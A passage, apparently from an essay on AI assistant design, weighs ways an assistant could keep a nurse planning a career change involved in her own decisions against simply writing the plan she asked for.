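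| Design | What the assistant might do | What she would do herself | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before answers | Ask what she would miss about nursing before it names any jobs | Choose the goal and state it | She can't consider jobs she has never heard of |
| Her ideas first | Ask for three options before it shows its own | Generate options | She may type anything to get past the question |
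| Criticism of her draft | Point out that her schedule leaves no time to retake a module | Break the goal into steps | She has to write a draft |
| Compulsory check | Ask her to name an assumption behind its plan before she saves it | Check the plan | She may still miss what the plan leaves out |
| Weekly question | Ask what has changed before it updates the plan | Check progress and revise the goal | It would be tedious in weeks when nothing has changed |
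| Feedback on her use | List which decisions came from her and which from it | Notice what she has handed over | It comes after she has made the decisions |

If she asks only for monthly steps, she has already chosen her goal, and questioning it again would waste her time. The assistant should ask about limits it would otherwise have to guess, such as whether she could live on half pay, and then write the schedule.

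If a user asks for ten occupations, the best-supported choice is for the assistant to have her write a few of her own first. The assistant should still show her its list afterward, because the list may include jobs she doesn't know exist.

If a user asks for a complete plan for a career change, asking her one question about what she wants from the change would probably do more good than requiring her to check the finished schedule. She will soon notice a badly timed course, but she may not reconsider her choice of job for years.

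Feedback is harder to give on a career plan than on fractions. Maier's software could recognize a request for the full answer because every problem had one. For a plan, the software would have to trace who introduced each decision, as Kim's group did. That analysis surprised some of the people who saw it, so a similar one might help the nurse.

Often, though, the assistant should just do what she asked. She gains nothing by copying course dates into a calendar herself. Extra questions also make no sense when she has already done the thinking, as the student with the formatting error had.

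Plain delegation is also better when the user would otherwise probably have no plan. An assistant that made the student with attention difficulties order her own steps would bring back the problem she wanted it to solve. If the nurse is tired and says after one question that she just wants a plan, the assistant should write it and mark the parts it guessed, so she can revisit them when she is less tired.
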